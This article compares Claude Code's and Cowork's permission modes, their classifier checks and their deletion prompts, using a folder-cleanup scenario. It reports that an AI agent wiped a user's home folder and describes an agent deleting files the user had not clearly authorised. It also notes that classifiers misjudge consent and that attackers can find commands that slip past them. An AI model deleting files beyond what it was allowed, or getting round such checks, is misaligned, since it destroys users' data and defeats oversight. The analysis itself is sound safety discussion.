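The researchers tested the design using other companies' models both to do the work and to review it, so these figures do not describe the product Anthropic sells. The design helped only a little with hidden effects.

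Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in a sealed copy of the project. A reviewing model then receives a short report of what changed, and the software keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's own check in Claude Code with this system, harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext. However, they were evaluating their own system and did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. The idea would still suit Cowork well, because the report would show mistakes that look harmless in the command, such as one that turns 120 photographs into one.

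### The modes side by side

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's permission modes. In the table, "check" means the automated review, and the last two rows list what no mode approves automatically.

| Mode | Edits in the folder | Deletions in the folder | Other shell commands | Network and connectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cowork: Manual** | Asks; extent not documented | Asks before permanent deletion | Asks; extent not documented | Asks, unless the user chose "Always allow" |
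| **Cowork: Auto** | No routine prompt; extent of check not documented | Asks before permanent deletion | No routine prompt; extent of check not documented | Check reviews most connector tools and web fetching |
| **Cowork: Skip** | Run | Not clearly documented | Run | Run |
| **Claude Code: Manual** | Asks | Asks | Asks, except for commands that only read | Asks in most cases |
| **Claude Code: accept-edits** | Run | Run | Asks, except for commands that only read and a few that manage files | Asks in most cases |
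| **Claude Code: plan** | Blocked until the user approves the plan | Check reviews the command | Check reviews | Check reviews commands that use the network |
| **Claude Code: auto** | Run | Check reviews the command | Check reviews | Check reviews |
| **Claude Code: bypass** | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| **No Cowork mode approves** | Nothing listed | Permanent deletion, with Skip unclear | Nothing listed | Connector tools set to "Always ask" |
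| **No Claude Code mode approves** | Edits that match an ask rule | Deleting the home folder, the whole project folder or similar | Commands that match an ask rule | Connector tools that an organisation set to ask |

In Claude Code's accept-edits mode, Claude can edit, move, copy and delete files inside the working folder without a prompt. A programmer who turns it on to avoid approving every small code change has also agreed to deletions. By default, Cowork asks before permanently deleting any file.

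Plan mode is the most cautious choice for an unfamiliar folder because Claude writes a plan that the user can correct before any editing starts. Cowork has no mode of that name, but users can ask for a plan in their request.

Claude Code's safeguard against deleting important folders applies even in bypass mode. The command that wiped a user's home folder in December 2025 named that folder explicitly, so Claude Code should now stop it and show a prompt. In auto and bypass modes, the terminal prompt has a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody answers. Anthropic warns that the safeguard can miss some commands, and it covers only the standard deletion commands. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn it off in bypass mode with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously".

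### "Clean up this folder"

Suppose the freelance translator from the earlier example, who has 400 files in her Downloads folder, leaves the default mode on and types "clean up this folder".

In Claude Code, the request would go roughly as follows:

1. Claude lists the files. This only reads, so it runs at once.
2. Claude creates subfolders and moves the documents, photos and invoices into them. The classifier reviews these commands and probably allows them, because Anthropic's default rules permit ordinary file operations in the working folder.
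3. Claude decides that the 60 old installers are rubbish and tries to delete them. The default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and "clean up" does not clearly authorise it. The classifier should block the command.
4. Claude receives the reason. It might move the installers to a folder called "To delete", or ask her.

If all goes well, she sees no prompt and loses nothing. If the classifier takes "clean up" as consent to delete, the installers are deleted, also without a prompt. Anthropic found this kind of mistake in most of the misses. If she had written "delete the old installers", the classifier would probably have allowed the command, and that would have been correct.

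In Cowork's Auto mode:

1. Claude lists the files through the desktop app, which checks that the folder is connected.
2. Claude sorts them into subfolders, presumably without a prompt.
3. Before Claude permanently deletes the installers, Cowork shows a prompt, and she has to select "Allow".

Here she decides whether to delete the installers. She knows whether she still needs an installer for a program that is no longer sold, which neither Claude nor a classifier can determine. But Anthropic does not document how much one "Allow" covers, so approving the deletion of the installers might also let Claude delete other files.

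Neither product protects her much in step 2 if Claude moves one invoice onto another with the same name. Claude Code's classifier may allow the move because its input does not show that the name is taken, and Cowork's deletion prompt may not cover overwriting.

In Claude Code, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking what the user meant. That suits a programmer who wants a long job finished overnight. But when a request is as vague as "clean up this folder", asking "Should I delete anything, or only sort?" at the start would probably prevent more damage than checking each command.

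### Finer rules or a fixed check

Claude Code gives its users far more control. One ask rule can make it stop for approval before every standard deletion command, even in auto mode, which nearly reproduces Cowork's deletion prompt. A deny rule can block these commands altogether. Users can also say "don't delete anything" in the conversation, and the classifier will treat this as a reason to block. Anthropic warns that such an instruction can get lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for a guarantee.

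A programmer who knows which folders matter can therefore fit the rules to the project. But a script can get around such rules, and users have to write them before anything goes wrong, usually in a settings file. Someone who has never opened a terminal is unlikely to do that.

Cowork users have much less to configure. They choose the folders, one of three modes and, if they like, a permission level for each connector tool. The deletion prompt is on from the start, and no one can weaken it with a badly written rule. It is also worded in terms of files, which most people understand better than commands.

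But a cautious Cowork user has few ways to get more protection. A translator who wants Claude to rename her invoices but never replace one cannot set a rule for this that the software enforces. She can put the instruction in her request and hope Claude follows it, or switch to Manual. Anthropic documents Cowork's permission prompts less fully than Claude Code's, so she cannot easily find out which actions Manual would stop.

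Cowork's approach still seems better for most office workers because its simple protection is always on, and few of them set up a more powerful one.

### What an automated check cannot replace

The practical case for auto mode is strong because people approve nearly everything, while the classifier at least checks each command it receives as thoroughly at the end of a long session as at the start. If a check produces no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas a tired user who is unsure tends to approve it.

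The main argument against replacing the user's consent with a classifier's check is that a classifier can estimate whether an action is dangerous and whether the user's words seem to allow it, but only the user knows what she wants. Anthropic's own analysis of the misses supports this argument, because the classifier usually identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented.

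Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. That is harder to accept when a model approved the action without showing it to them than when they approved it themselves.

A classifier's mistakes may also be more correlated than people's, because different people overlook different things, while a weakness in one classifier affects everyone who uses it. An attacker who finds a command that gets past the classifier can try it on many users at once.

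The published results also come almost entirely from programming. Anthropic writes that its August data apply specifically to Claude Code, though it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. It has published no comparable error rates for Cowork, where auto mode is now the default and people do other kinds of work, such as sorting tax records and family photographs.

A weakness of relying on consent is that people may not read the prompt. A rare prompt about deleting photographs is probably easier to take seriously than one more prompt about a line of code, but nobody has published a test of how Cowork users respond to such prompts.

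Anthropic advises Cowork users to switch to Manual when a task involves sensitive files or when mistakes would be hard to undo. Tidying a folder that has no backup fits that description, but Manual isn't the default, so the people who most need it have to know to switch.
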